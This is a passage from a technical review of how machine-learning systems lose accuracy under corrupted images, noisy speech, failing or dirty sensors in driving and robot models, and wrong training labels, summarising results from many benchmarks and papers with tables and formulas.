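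Saxena and colleagues attribute the accuracy lost on enlarged pictures to artefacts of interpolation, the calculation of new pixels from their neighbours. But enlarging a picture doesn't in itself remove detail, and part of the loss may come from how a model's software resizes, crops or divides a picture six times as wide. If so, the fault lies in preparing the image and may be easier to fix than a weakness in the network.

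Some changes to a picture can also alter the correct answer, but the benchmark keeps the original one. Mirroring a picture changes which object is on the left, and inverting its colours changes the answer to a question about colour. On average, the largest losses on MMBench were in questions about image style and comparisons of attributes, where changing the picture could easily change the correct answer.

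Ordinary blur seems to do less harm than warping, but one direct test of blur used only 100 images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) applied a moderate Gaussian blur to images on which two models had both answered correctly. One model is about 15 times the size of the other, yet each got three answers wrong after the blur, a loss of 3 percentage points. With so few images, the true loss could be anywhere from under 1% to more than 8%, so the test can't show that the two models are equally robust.

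### Why the losses are smaller on the reasoning test

The models probably lose less on MMMU-Pro because their scores there depend less on the picture, rather than because reasoning makes up for the damage. Removing the picture altogether lowers the nine models' scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where they can answer many questions from the text alone or get them wrong even with the picture.

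The difference disappears when the loss is measured as a share of what the image contributes. High-severity changes removed an average of 9.7% of that contribution on MMBench and 13.0% on MMMU-Pro. The second figure is less reliable because it comes from dividing by small numbers, but it is not evidence that reasoning protects the models.

The results within the Qwen family fit this explanation. On MMMU-Pro, the picture adds 7.1 points to the accuracy of the smallest model, 11.4 to that of the middle one and 17.0 to that of the largest, and their worst losses are 7.4, 9.0 and 14.5 points respectively. The version of the middle model that writes out its reasoning is more accurate on clean images (50.0% against 35.2%) but has a larger worst loss, at 23.1 points. As models get better at using pictures to solve hard problems, they may also lose more accuracy when the pictures are damaged.

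### People and networks on the same images

Researchers first judged networks on noisy images by comparing them with people. *A study and comparison of human and deep learning recognition performance under visual distortions*, by Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam (2017), tested both with Gaussian noise and blur. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich's summary, people were more robust than the networks, even after the networks had trained on noisy or blurred images.

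In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on noisy and elastically deformed images. Training a network on one corruption did not prepare it for others. People and networks also made different patterns of errors, which suggests that they rely on different information in the image.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman". They based this on the networks' relative mean corruption error (relative mCE), not on a test of how many ImageNet-C images people can recognise.

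The networks in all these comparisons are now old. Accuracy on ImageNet-C has doubled, from 39% for ResNet-50 to 78% for Noisy Student and BEiTv2-L. The 2017 experiments are good evidence that people outperformed networks at the time, but we can't tell from them whether people still do.

There is better evidence that people and networks still used different information after networks had become much more robust. Orhan tested the ResNeXt networks on 1,201 images that Geirhos and colleagues made for a later study. Each image combines the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People chose the category that matched the outline in 95.9% of cases. The network trained only on ImageNet did so in 25.9%, and the largest Instagram-trained network in 42.8%.

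A network that relies on texture could be vulnerable to noise and blur, which destroy fine surface detail before outlines. In support of this, Hendrycks and Dietterich report that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and versions with altered textures had an mCE of 69.3, compared with 76.7 without the altered versions. But the largest Instagram-trained network reached 45.7 while still classifying by texture more often than by outline, so a network can evidently become much more robust without recognising objects as people do.

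### Speech recognition

Speech researchers have long treated noise as a normal part of the task, because street sounds and other voices are hard to avoid. Their usual score is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with the correct text and counts the differences:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct text.

A lower WER is better. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that WER can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, so by this measure a transcript that scores higher is worse than none. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words.

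*WhisperVC-AV* (2026) gives a full set of results for recognising whispered speech, a difficult task. A system called WhisperVC first converts the whisper to a normal voice, then a version of OpenAI's Whisper, a general speech recogniser, transcribes it. The researchers mixed the recordings with everyday sounds such as crowds, dial tones and squeaking doors at six signal-to-noise ratios.

The table compares these results with those for Whisper Tiny, the smallest version of the recogniser, which *ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested on Javanese and Sundanese. "Added" is the increase over the error on clean speech, in percentage points.

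| SNR | WhisperVC, CER | Added | Whisper Tiny, WER | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.7% | | 60.4% | |
| 20 dB | 16.0% | 2.3 | 63.2% | 2.8 |
| 15 dB | 17.7% | 4.0 | 67.0% | 6.6 |
| 10 dB | 23.9% | 10.2 | 72.2% | 11.8 |
| 5 dB | 36.4% | 22.7 | 84.0% | 23.6 |
| 0 dB | 53.0% | 39.3 | 101.5% | 41.0 |

In both cases, the added error roughly doubles with each 5 dB drop in signal-to-noise ratio. Noise at 20 dB barely changes the scores, but at 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally strong, it adds about 40 points to the error. The two sets of figures use different units, languages and systems, so their similar size is probably a coincidence. The pattern they share is more informative, because it means that a test at 20 dB alone would make either system look almost immune to noise.

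Whisper Tiny's word error rate (WER) is high even without noise. It rises to 148.9% at −10 dB but falls to 121.8% at −20 dB, where the noise is ten times as powerful. The model can hardly have recognised more of the speech at −20 dB, but it may have produced fewer extra words, so a lower WER in very strong noise does not necessarily mean better recognition. Training on noisy speech lowered the WER at 0 dB to 90.9% but raised it on clean speech to 65.1%.

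Another source of information can replace some of what noise destroys. *WhisperVC-AV* describes a system that uses video as well as sound. The system's CER was on average 9.1 points lower than WhisperVC's over the six noise levels, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.8 to 10.5 points, so the benefit is well established for these recordings.

Larger speech recognisers generally cope better with noise. *ASR Under Noise* reports that smaller versions of Whisper deteriorate more, and an experiment in *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) suggests why. To save computing time, the researchers discarded part of the audio information inside two versions of Whisper. On clean speech, the most drastic reduction described raised WER by 3.7 points for Whisper Small and 0.9 for the much larger Large-v3. With Gaussian noise at 0 dB, it raised WER by 57.5 and 28.6 points respectively.

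Clean speech therefore contains more information than a recogniser needs, and a large model can do without more of it than a small one. Noise removes this surplus. A milder form of the shortcut, which discarded information only after the network had processed the whole recording, changed WER by no more than about one point at any noise level, presumably because the network had already combined information from neighbouring moments.

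As with image classifiers, speech systems with similar scores on clean input can lose very different amounts of accuracy on harder input. In October and November 2026, Mansoor and colleagues tested 11 current systems on dictated English messages. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had WERs of 7.4% and 7.3% on speech in a quiet room, but 34.7% and 8.8% on whispered messages, where the signal is weaker. Zoom Scribe left out 28% of the whispered words, and GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 1%.

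These recordings come from one speaker and include only 16 whispered messages, but a second test on 107 speakers showed the same division. Four systems, including Zoom Scribe, lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others lost less than 2%.

Errors can also arise before the audio reaches the network. Many applications first use a separate program to detect speech and discard silence. When Mansoor and colleagues added such a detector, Whisper's WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, because the detector mistook much of the whispering for silence.

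## What happens when a sensor is dirty, blocked or failing?

Mud on a camera lens damages a picture differently from the grain of a dark photograph. Grain changes each pixel independently, so a network can often make up for a bad pixel using its neighbours or the next frame. Mud covers a connected area. If 30% of the pixels go missing independently, the chance of losing all 25 pixels in a given 5 × 5 block is less than one in a trillion, but a patch of mud over 30% of the picture hides thousands of such blocks completely. Averaging 25 frames of a still scene cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a fifth, but it doesn't remove the mud, which stays in the same place in every frame. A broken cable can cut off all of a sensor's data at once.

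Vehicles and robots often carry several sensors, partly so that one can stand in for another. In tests so far, most systems that combine cameras with LiDAR lost little accuracy when cameras were dirty or missing, but lost much of their accuracy when the LiDAR failed.

### Simulating dirt, scratches and lost signals

The public data set nuScenes contains 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each through Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR with 32 laser beams. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025, *Descriptor*) extended it into Occluded nuScenes, which adds simulated damage to all three kinds of sensor. The labels stay the same, so researchers can test a network on the same scene with and without the damage.

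For cameras, I is the clean picture, I′ the damaged one, and ∗ stands for blurring or smearing.

| Damage | Formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | I′ = I + α(M₀ + M₁ + M₂), clipped to 0–255 | M₀, M₁ and M₂ are layers of randomly placed patches; α is the opacity, 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Water | I′ = (1 − α)(K ∗ I) + αO | K smears the picture in one direction; O is a layer of droplets; α is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
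| Scratches | I′ = (1 − a)I + aS | S is a picture of scratches; a is its opacity at each pixel |
| Haze | I′ = (1 − M)I + G ∗ (M·I) | M is near 1 where the lens is soiled and 0 where it is clean; G is a Gaussian blur |

These formulas have side effects. In the water formula, α controls only the droplets, so the smear covers the whole picture even at the mildest setting. The haze formula can produce a false outline. Blurring an evenly grey wall should change nothing, but with a sharp-edged mask the formula makes the wall half as bright just inside the edge and one and a half times as bright just outside it. Kumar and colleagues soften the mask, which weakens the outline but doesn't fully remove it.

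The program can simulate radar damage by switching off one of the five radars, deleting a chosen percentage of one radar's points, or shifting every point by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 2 metres along each axis. At 2 metres, a point typically moves about 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane. The program picks the failed radar afresh for each frame, so the blind spot moves around the car. A network that combines several frames would compensate for this more easily than for a real broken radar, which stays broken.

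For LiDAR, the program can delete all points on one side of the car, or only those within a wedge. With x pointing forwards and θ the horizontal angle from straight ahead, a forward wedge of width φ removes every point with

x > 0 and |θ| ≤ φ/2.

A simulated LiDAR fault can remove every point in a 90-degree wedge, which hides a quarter of the surroundings and leaves the rest intact. It can also delete p percent of the points at random, which leaves N(1 − p/100) of the original N and thins the data in every direction. Random deletion affects distant objects most, because they reflect few points to begin with. If 90% of the points are deleted, an object with 50 points almost always keeps some, but one with five points has a 59% chance of losing them all.

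Random deletion only roughly approximates fog. In Robo3D, Kong and colleagues multiply the strength of each reflection by e^(−2αr), where r is the distance and α now measures the density of the fog. With α at 0.03 per metre, 55% of the signal remains from an object 10 metres away but only 5% from one at 50 metres. Fog can also create false points. When the droplets' reflection is stronger than the object's, the simulation moves the point into the fog.

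### Three models, three tasks

Kumar and colleagues checked Occluded nuScenes on three networks that turn sensor readings into a bird's-eye view of the car's surroundings.

| Model | Task and score | Clean | Damaged | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBEV | Marking the area covered by vehicles (IoU) | 47.4 | 34.3 | 27.6% |
| BEVCar | Marking roads and other map features (mean IoU) | 70.9 | 60.1 | 15.2% |
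| BEVFusion | Detecting objects in 3D (mAP) | 56.6 | 48.6 | 14.1% |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the prediction and the correct answer share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Mean average precision (mAP) is average precision, the detection score described earlier, averaged over object types.

The drop rates can't be used to rank the models, because each model does a different task. For example, a network may be able to guess the hidden part of a road from the visible part, but it has no such clue to a fully hidden car. The results table also omits the type and strength of the damage, which vary widely. By one measure of image similarity, the heaviest dirt changed the pictures about 12 times as much as the haze did. The results establish little more than that the simulated damage worsens the performance of all three networks.

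### Losing the cameras or the LiDAR

A separate experiment on BEVFusion is more informative because it damages one sensor at a time. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) put simulated haze on the camera lenses or deleted 90% of the LiDAR points at random, without retraining the network.

| Sensors in use | Damage | Clean mAP | Damaged mAP | Drop rate |
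|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | haze | 35.6 | 20.9 | 41% |
| LiDAR only | 90% of points deleted | 64.7 | 34.1 | 47% |
| Both | haze on the cameras | 68.5 | 65.7 | 4% |
| Both | 90% of LiDAR points deleted | 68.5 | 50.1 | 27% |

Haze on a lens and deleted laser points have no common scale, so comparing them could be unfair to either sensor. The single-sensor results provide a rough check. Haze lowered the camera-only version's score by 41% and deletion lowered the LiDAR-only version's by 47%, so the two faults were about equally bad for a system with no backup. With both sensors in use, the LiDAR fault still did more than six times as much damage as the camera fault, so BEVFusion evidently depends much more on LiDAR than on camera input.

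The cameras did help, and they helped more as the LiDAR got worse.

| LiDAR points deleted | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, LiDAR and clean cameras | Gain from the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 | 3.8 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 | 4.7 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 | 16.0 |

In one scene, the LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion missed an object after losing 90% of its points and found it about two and a half seconds later, when the object was closer. The full version, which also had clean camera images, found it straight away.

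Even the most severe of these tests left a tenth of the LiDAR points. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* removed all the points in 2022, and all three fusion systems tested scored zero, although their cameras still worked. A camera-only detector scored 34.9 in the same benchmark, so the images contained usable information, but the fusion systems could not use it without LiDAR points.

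A second test in that benchmark shows the dependence on LiDAR more clearly. Dark, wet cars sometimes reflect so little laser light that the LiDAR misses them, so the test deleted all the points on each object with a probability of one half. A system that relied only on LiDAR should lose about half its score, and the LiDAR-only detector CenterPoint did, falling from 56.8 to 28.4. TransFusion, the best fusion system, lost a similar share, falling from 66.9 to 34.6, even though the missing objects were still visible in its camera images.

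With five of its six cameras switched off, TransFusion still scored 64.4, because its cameras contributed little even when all six worked. MVX-Net relied more on its cameras, and its score fell from 61.0 to 17.5 when only the front camera was left. That is far below what CenterPoint scored with an intact LiDAR and no cameras. A second sensor can therefore make a system more fragile if the network can't ignore it once it fails.

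*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fusion detectors on ten kinds of fault, each at three severities. The table shows, for some of these faults, what share of their score on clean data the worst and best detectors kept, averaged over the severities.

| Fault | Sensors affected | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, visibility 300 to 50 metres | both | 58.3% | 80.6% |
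| LiDAR reduced from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4 | LiDAR | 63.3% | 78.6% |
| Frozen frames, 20% to 60% of the time | both | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| Snow | both | 74.8% | 83.3% |
| Camera frames missing, 20% to 60% | cameras | 84.2% | 98.5% |
| 70% to 90% of laser points deleted | LiDAR | 85.1% | 92.5% |
| Darkness | cameras | 92.9% | 98.8% |

Losing lidar beams was the worst fault for four of the five detectors, and fog was the worst for the fifth, DeepInteraction. With cameras missing, performance fell by less than 5% for those four but by 16% for DeepInteraction, which mixes camera and lidar data early and gives them equal weight.

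The percentages look milder than those from the earlier tests partly because Beemelmanns and colleagues use the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which tends to fall less than mAP. NDS combines mAP with how accurately the system estimates properties such as an object's size and position. When half the objects vanished from the LiDAR's view in the 2022 tests, TransFusion lost 48% of its mAP but only 24% of its NDS.

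The most robust detector overall was CMT, which had been trained with one sensor randomly missing. SparseFusion, which came second, runs separate detection branches for the cameras and the LiDAR and exchanges limited information between them, so a fault in one branch affects the other less. The five detectors differ in too many ways to prove which feature is responsible, but both approaches make sense for a system that has to keep working when it loses a sensor. MultiCorrupt always leaves at least four LiDAR beams, so it doesn't show whether either detector would avoid the zero scores of 2022.

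A backup sensor protects against mud on one sensor much better than against fog or snow, which degrade the cameras and the LiDAR together.

### Lost beams and false points

MultiCorrupt also shows that removing whole laser beams lowers detectors' scores more than deleting points at random. Deleting 70% to 90% of the points at random left every detector with at least 85% of its score. Removing half to seven eighths of the beams left none with more than 79%, although it deletes fewer points on average. Random deletion leaves a few points almost everywhere, but each beam scans at its own vertical angle, so removing whole beams opens wide horizontal gaps, and a distant car can fall between two remaining beams.

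Robo3D covers LiDAR faults in more detail. Kong and colleagues tested 34 models and variants on object detection and segmentation, which assigns a class such as "car" or "road" to every laser point. The benchmark is built around LiDAR, so it can't show whether cameras would compensate for these faults.

One simulated fault is crosstalk, in which laser pulses from another vehicle produce false readings. On the nuScenes data, the simulation displaced 3%, 7% or 12% of the points, which cut the segmentation score of MinkUNet-18 from 75.8 to 26.6. Removing a quarter, half or three quarters of the beams reduced it only to 68.5. For this network, a few displaced points did far more harm than many missing ones, presumably because it has learned to treat every point as a real surface.

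Other models were vulnerable to different faults. The segmentation network GFNet scored 66.8 with crosstalk and 64.5 with missing beams. Object detectors on the same data kept 77% to 84% of their scores under crosstalk but only 46% to 58% when the simulation imitated a sparser LiDAR by removing beams and then half of the remaining points. Kong and colleagues suggest that detectors tolerate shifted points better because they only have to find whole objects. On KITTI, an older driving data set, imitating a sparser sensor hurt five of seven detectors the most, and snow hurt the other two the most. Wet ground, which absorbs some of the laser light, had almost no effect on detectors on either data set.

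The most dangerous fault depends on the task, the network and the LiDAR that recorded the training data, so an engineer can't identify it from a published list.

### Real dirt on real lenses

Simulated dirt lets researchers compare the same scene with a clean and a dirty lens, but they decide what the dirt looks like. For *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) collected examples of real soiling. Their set has 76,448 pictures from cameras mounted around a car, a little over half of them soiled. They published part of it in WoodScape, a larger set of driving pictures from wide-angle fisheye cameras. The haze in Occluded nuScenes copies the outlines of real soiling from WoodScape but still imitates its optical effect with a blur.

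The annotators marked each soiled area as opaque if nothing behind it was visible, or transparent if it blurred or distorted the scene but let its colours through. The substance alone didn't determine the label. Water was often opaque in these pictures, and a simulation that treats it as a see-through smear would not reproduce this. Uřičář and colleagues also found that rain hits a moving car's lens in hard splashes, unlike the slow drips in an earlier laboratory set-up.

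About a third of the soiled test pictures contained both kinds of soiling. Most simulations apply one kind at a time.

Real dirt is hard to label because it has no fixed shape or texture, people disagree about its severity, and transparent soiling looks much like motion blur. Uřičář and colleagues divided pictures into tiles of 64 × 64 pixels and trained a network to find the soiled ones. It found about 99% of the soiled tiles, but between 29% and 41% of the tiles it flagged were clean. False alarms set off the lens washer and drain its water tank.

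SoilingNet measures how well a network detects dirt, but not how much the dirt reduces accuracy on other tasks, and a soiled picture has no clean copy of the same moment to compare it with. As a compromise, researchers building the LiDAR-camera benchmark of 2022 sprayed mud on a transparent film, placed the film on a lens, photographed a white background through it, and pasted the mud spots onto driving pictures. With the mud added, the score of the camera-only detector DETR3D fell from 34.9 to 14.3.

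*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* concludes from this that networks handle a black picture better than a dirty one. The results don't support such a general claim. DETR3D scored higher with its front camera missing (25.8) than with mud on the lenses, but it still had five clean cameras. With only the front camera working, it scored 3.3, much lower than with mud. A fair test would compare mud on one lens with a blackout of the same camera.

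### Objects that are partly hidden

One object can also hide another even when every sensor works perfectly. This occlusion usually ends as the car or the object moves, whereas dirt stays on the lens. Adding a different kind of sensor in the same place helps little, because a van that hides a pedestrian from the camera generally hides the pedestrian from the LiDAR too. A sensor in a different position would help more.

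*RoboStressBench* (2026) tests vision-language models in robot settings with about 7,200 examples covering 16 difficulties, including partial occlusion. Wu, Zhao and colleagues group partial occlusion with bent, stacked and cluttered objects, and report that this group particularly harms a model's ability to locate things and judge spatial relations.

One test measured the loss directly by asking the same questions about pictures before and after editing in a difficulty. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 family but only from 10.0% to 9.9% for InternVL3.5, whose accuracy was already too low to fall much. These figures pool all the difficulties, including glare and transparent surfaces, so they don't isolate the loss due to hidden objects.

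### Robots with hidden objects and missing cameras

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) hides a controlled share of an object, from 25% to 100%, while a robot arm tries to pick it up. It tests six models over about 196,000 simulated attempts at 40 tasks. Three are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The other three also learn to predict how the scene will change. Each robot has one camera outside the scene and another on its wrist.

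| Condition | Mean success of the six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.8% | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Target object masked | 89.5% | 81.0% | 93.4% |
| Whole frames briefly blacked out or noisy | 77.6% | 67.9% | 86.0% |
| Gripper or points of contact masked | 57.4% | 16.2% | 71.6% |
| One camera delayed or frozen | 23.3% | 16.6% | 34.5% |
| One camera missing | 21.5% | 10.1% | 29.3% |

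Hiding the object the robot was supposed to pick up lowered success by only seven percentage points on average. A further test suggests that the models had largely memorised the object's position instead of working it out from what remained visible. When the researchers moved the target and put a different object in its usual place, success fell from 97% to 22% for the model π0.5 and from 99% to 5% for FastWAM. The robots often reached for the usual spot and touched the wrong object. Good performance with a hidden object can therefore reflect memorisation rather than robustness.

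The gripper's position changes throughout the task, so the model can't memorise it. Masking the gripper did more harm than masking the object in all six models.

The results for missing cameras resemble those for LiDAR. Having two cameras didn't give any of the six models a reliable backup. Five depended mainly on the wrist camera, succeeding in 20% to 49% of attempts with only that camera and in 15% or fewer with only the outside camera. The sixth, LaWAM, depended mainly on the outside camera, succeeding in 35% of attempts with only that camera and in 1% with only the wrist camera.

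The models usually recovered from short interruptions but not from the lasting loss of one view. Delayed pictures were nearly as harmful as missing ones, and they are harder to detect because each picture is sharp and only its timing is wrong. A program that checks pictures for dirt or noise would not detect the delay.

The researchers repeated some conditions on a real arm, with two models, two tasks and ten attempts per condition, 200 attempts in all.

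| Task and model | Normal | Outside camera black | Outside camera delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, π0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pick and place, LaWAM | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Move an object, π0.5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Move an object, LaWAM | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a black outside camera made both robots fail almost every time, but too few for finer comparisons. LaWAM's fall from eight successes to four on the second task, for example, could be chance. With only its wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in 43% of simulated attempts but only one of 20 real ones, so the simulation overestimated its performance.

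Other robots steer by distance measurements instead of pictures. In *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning*, Meijer, Pantic and colleagues (2024) built a planner that guides a robot through cluttered spaces without a map. It takes in the distance to the nearest obstacle along many rays (for example, 1,024) spread in all directions. A neural network uses these distances to suggest a way around walls and dead ends, while a conventional safety layer keeps the robot from hitting anything. Meijer and colleagues report that the planner tolerates up to 30% sensor noise without performing worse.

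The safety layer's design helps to explain why scattered errors might do little harm, and why a blocked sensor could still be dangerous. Each ray that hits an obstacle produces a push fᵢ away from it, with a weight Aᵢ that depends on the robot's position and speed. The robot's acceleration combines all the pushes:

f = (Σ Aᵢ)⁺ Σ Aᵢfᵢ.

The weights are matrices and ⁺ generalises division to them, so f is a weighted average in which independent errors in neighbouring rays partly cancel. But dirt over part of the sensor would affect a whole group of neighbouring rays in the same way. If the blocked rays returned the maximum distance, the safety layer would not push the robot away from a wall on that side. If they returned a distance near zero, the layer would push the robot away from open space.

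## How does accuracy fall as more training labels are wrong?

Wrong training labels can cause mistakes even on clean inputs. How much accuracy falls depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. In *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), a network trained to sort pictures of clothing was still 87% accurate when 55% of its training labels were wrong at random. When the same share of labels was wrong but the errors fell on the pictures that were easiest to confuse, accuracy was only 57%.

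### Patterns of label noise

A transition matrix T describes how labels go wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines the entry Tᵢⱼ as the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. The table gives two matrices for photographs of cats, dogs and fish. Each row lists the probabilities of the labels "cat", "dog" and "fish" in that order.

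| True class | Symmetric noise | Class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| Dog | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 |
| Fish | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0, 0, 1 |

With symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, and the label noise rate here is 30%. With class-dependent noise, some confusions are more likely than others. If the three classes are equally common, the rate in the right-hand column is the average of 30%, 20% and 0%, or about 17%. Pair noise is an extreme form of class-dependent noise in which each class is confused with only one other.

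With input-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies within a class. Annotators might label a small, fluffy dog "cat" 40% of the time and a greyhound almost never. No single matrix can describe this, because each picture has its own probabilities.

### How many labels can be wrong before the best answer changes?

Let pⱼ be the probability that the true class of an input is j, K the number of classes and τ the label noise rate. Under symmetric noise, the input carries the label j with probability

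qⱼ = (1 − τ)pⱼ + τ(1 − pⱼ)/(K − 1) = τ/(K − 1) + [1 − τK/(K − 1)] pⱼ.

The term τ/(K − 1) is the same for every class, and the factor in square brackets is positive as long as τ is below (K − 1)/K. Below this limit, the most likely label is also the most likely true class, so the best possible classifier makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels. With ten classes the limit is 90%, where all ten labels are equally likely and carry no information about the input.

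Pair noise has a much lower limit. An input that certainly belongs to one class gets the right label with probability 1 − τ and one particular wrong label with probability τ, so the wrong label becomes more likely than the right one once τ passes 50%, however many classes there are.

If an input is ambiguous, class-dependent noise can change the best answer at an even lower rate of wrong labels. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) tested networks that sorted film reviews into two classes. They changed 40% of the labels in the first class and 5% in the second. A review with an 80% chance of belonging to the first class then has a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49 probability of carrying that label, so the second class becomes the better guess. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 58.1% for one of their networks, although most labels in both classes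 were correct.

These limits apply to an ideal classifier with unlimited data. Patrini and colleagues point out that even mild symmetric noise can make a linear classifier perform little better than random guessing. A flexible network can come closer to the ideal, but only with enough training examples.

Papers also define the noise rate differently. Patrini and colleagues draw the replacement label only from the wrong classes. Others draw it from all classes, so that some replacements are correct by chance. Replacing a fraction r of the labels in this way gives a true label noise rate of

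τ = r(K − 1)/K.

Replacing half the labels therefore makes 45% of them wrong with ten classes but only 25% with two.

### Networks can memorise random labels, yet still learn from very noisy ones

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced labels in a fixed training set with random ones. According to Song and colleagues, this work showed that a network can easily fit the whole training set at any level of label noise, but then performs poorly on test data. If every label is random, there is no connection between inputs and labels to learn, so a network can match all the training labels and still be only about 10% accurate on new images from ten equally common classes.

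Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported a seemingly opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept each image's correct label and added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. They drew the random labels from all classes and tested the networks on clean data.

| Data set | Random labels per correct label | Share of all labels that are correct | Test accuracy |
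|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 11% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 17% | 70% (true class among the top five) |

On MNIST, the correct label appeared about 11% of the time and each wrong label about 10%, so the share of wrong labels was just under the 90% limit.

The results are compatible because the two designs leave very different amounts of correct data. If 100 of every 101 labels in MNIST's fixed set of 60,000 images were random, only about 600 images would be sure to have the right label. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added random ones, which made the training set larger. They found that reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels with 10 random labels for each, and about 10,000 with 50 for each. A fixed set of 60,000 images would contain about 5,500 correct labels at the first ratio, which is enough, but only about 1,200 at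 the second, which is too few.

Training can pick out such a weak signal because it averages over many examples. The program adjusts the weights after each batch of 128 examples. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a batch contains on average just over one example whose label is sure to be right. The adjustments for random labels point in many directions and largely cancel out, while those for correct labels add up over many batches. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches gave higher accuracy. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as they increased the noise.

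The added examples were the same images with new labels, which could have made the task easier because the network couldn't memorise one label per image. Rolnick and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,500 correctly labelled images and put the random labels on different images. The results were almost identical. However, MNIST has only enough other images for about 23 random labels per correct one, so this check can't cover the most extreme case.

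### When training stops

The order in which networks learn also helps reconcile the two findings. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions. Accuracy on new inputs can therefore rise early in training and fall later, as the network fits the wrong labels.

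In *LiNC*, Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg (2026) measured how accuracy falls as more training labels are wrong, using ten sets of small medical images. They started with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last block and output layer, for 70 epochs (passes through the data). The table shows test accuracy averaged over the ten sets.

| Stated label noise rate | Best epoch | Last epoch |
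|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.4% | 84.9% |
| 20% | 87.1% | 78.9% |
| 30% | 85.6% | 72.4% |
| 40% | 83.6% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 81.9% | 58.8% |

Without added noise, the average was 89.1%. At a noise rate of 50%, the performance drop rate was therefore 8% at the best epoch and 34% at the last. Much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels can come from training for too long. The best-epoch figures are somewhat optimistic, though, because Moturu and colleagues picked the best epoch using the correctly labelled test set, which someone with only noisy labels wouldn't have.

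The true noise rates may also be lower than the stated ones. Two of the ten sets have only two classes, so their labels would carry no information if half were wrong. Yet at a stated noise rate of 50%, the network trained on one of them, a set of chest X-rays, was still 84.9% accurate at its best epoch and 78.8% at its last. Moturu and colleagues say they drew replacement labels only from the wrong classes, but this result would make more sense if they had drawn them from both classes, which would make the true rate 25%.

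### What makes the curve steeper?

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* compares four patterns of wrong labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing. For class-dependent noise, the wrong labels match the classes that a trained network tends to confuse. For concentrated noise, they fall on clusters of similar pictures. For input-dependent noise, the researchers took the pictures that a network came closest to putting in another class and gave them that class's label. The table shows accuracy on clean test pictures.

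| Label noise rate | Symmetric | Class-dependent | Concentrated | Input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 35% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 76% |
| 45% | 88% | 86% | 70% | 67% |
| 55% | 87% | 80% | 68% | 57% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

Accuracy barely falls as symmetric noise increases, as the 90% limit would suggest. Class-dependent noise does little more harm up to 45%, but accuracy collapses between 55% and 65%, probably because a wrong label becomes the most common one in many classes. Input-dependent noise lowers accuracy from the start, because similar pictures tend to carry the same wrong label and there are few correct labels among them to outweigh it.

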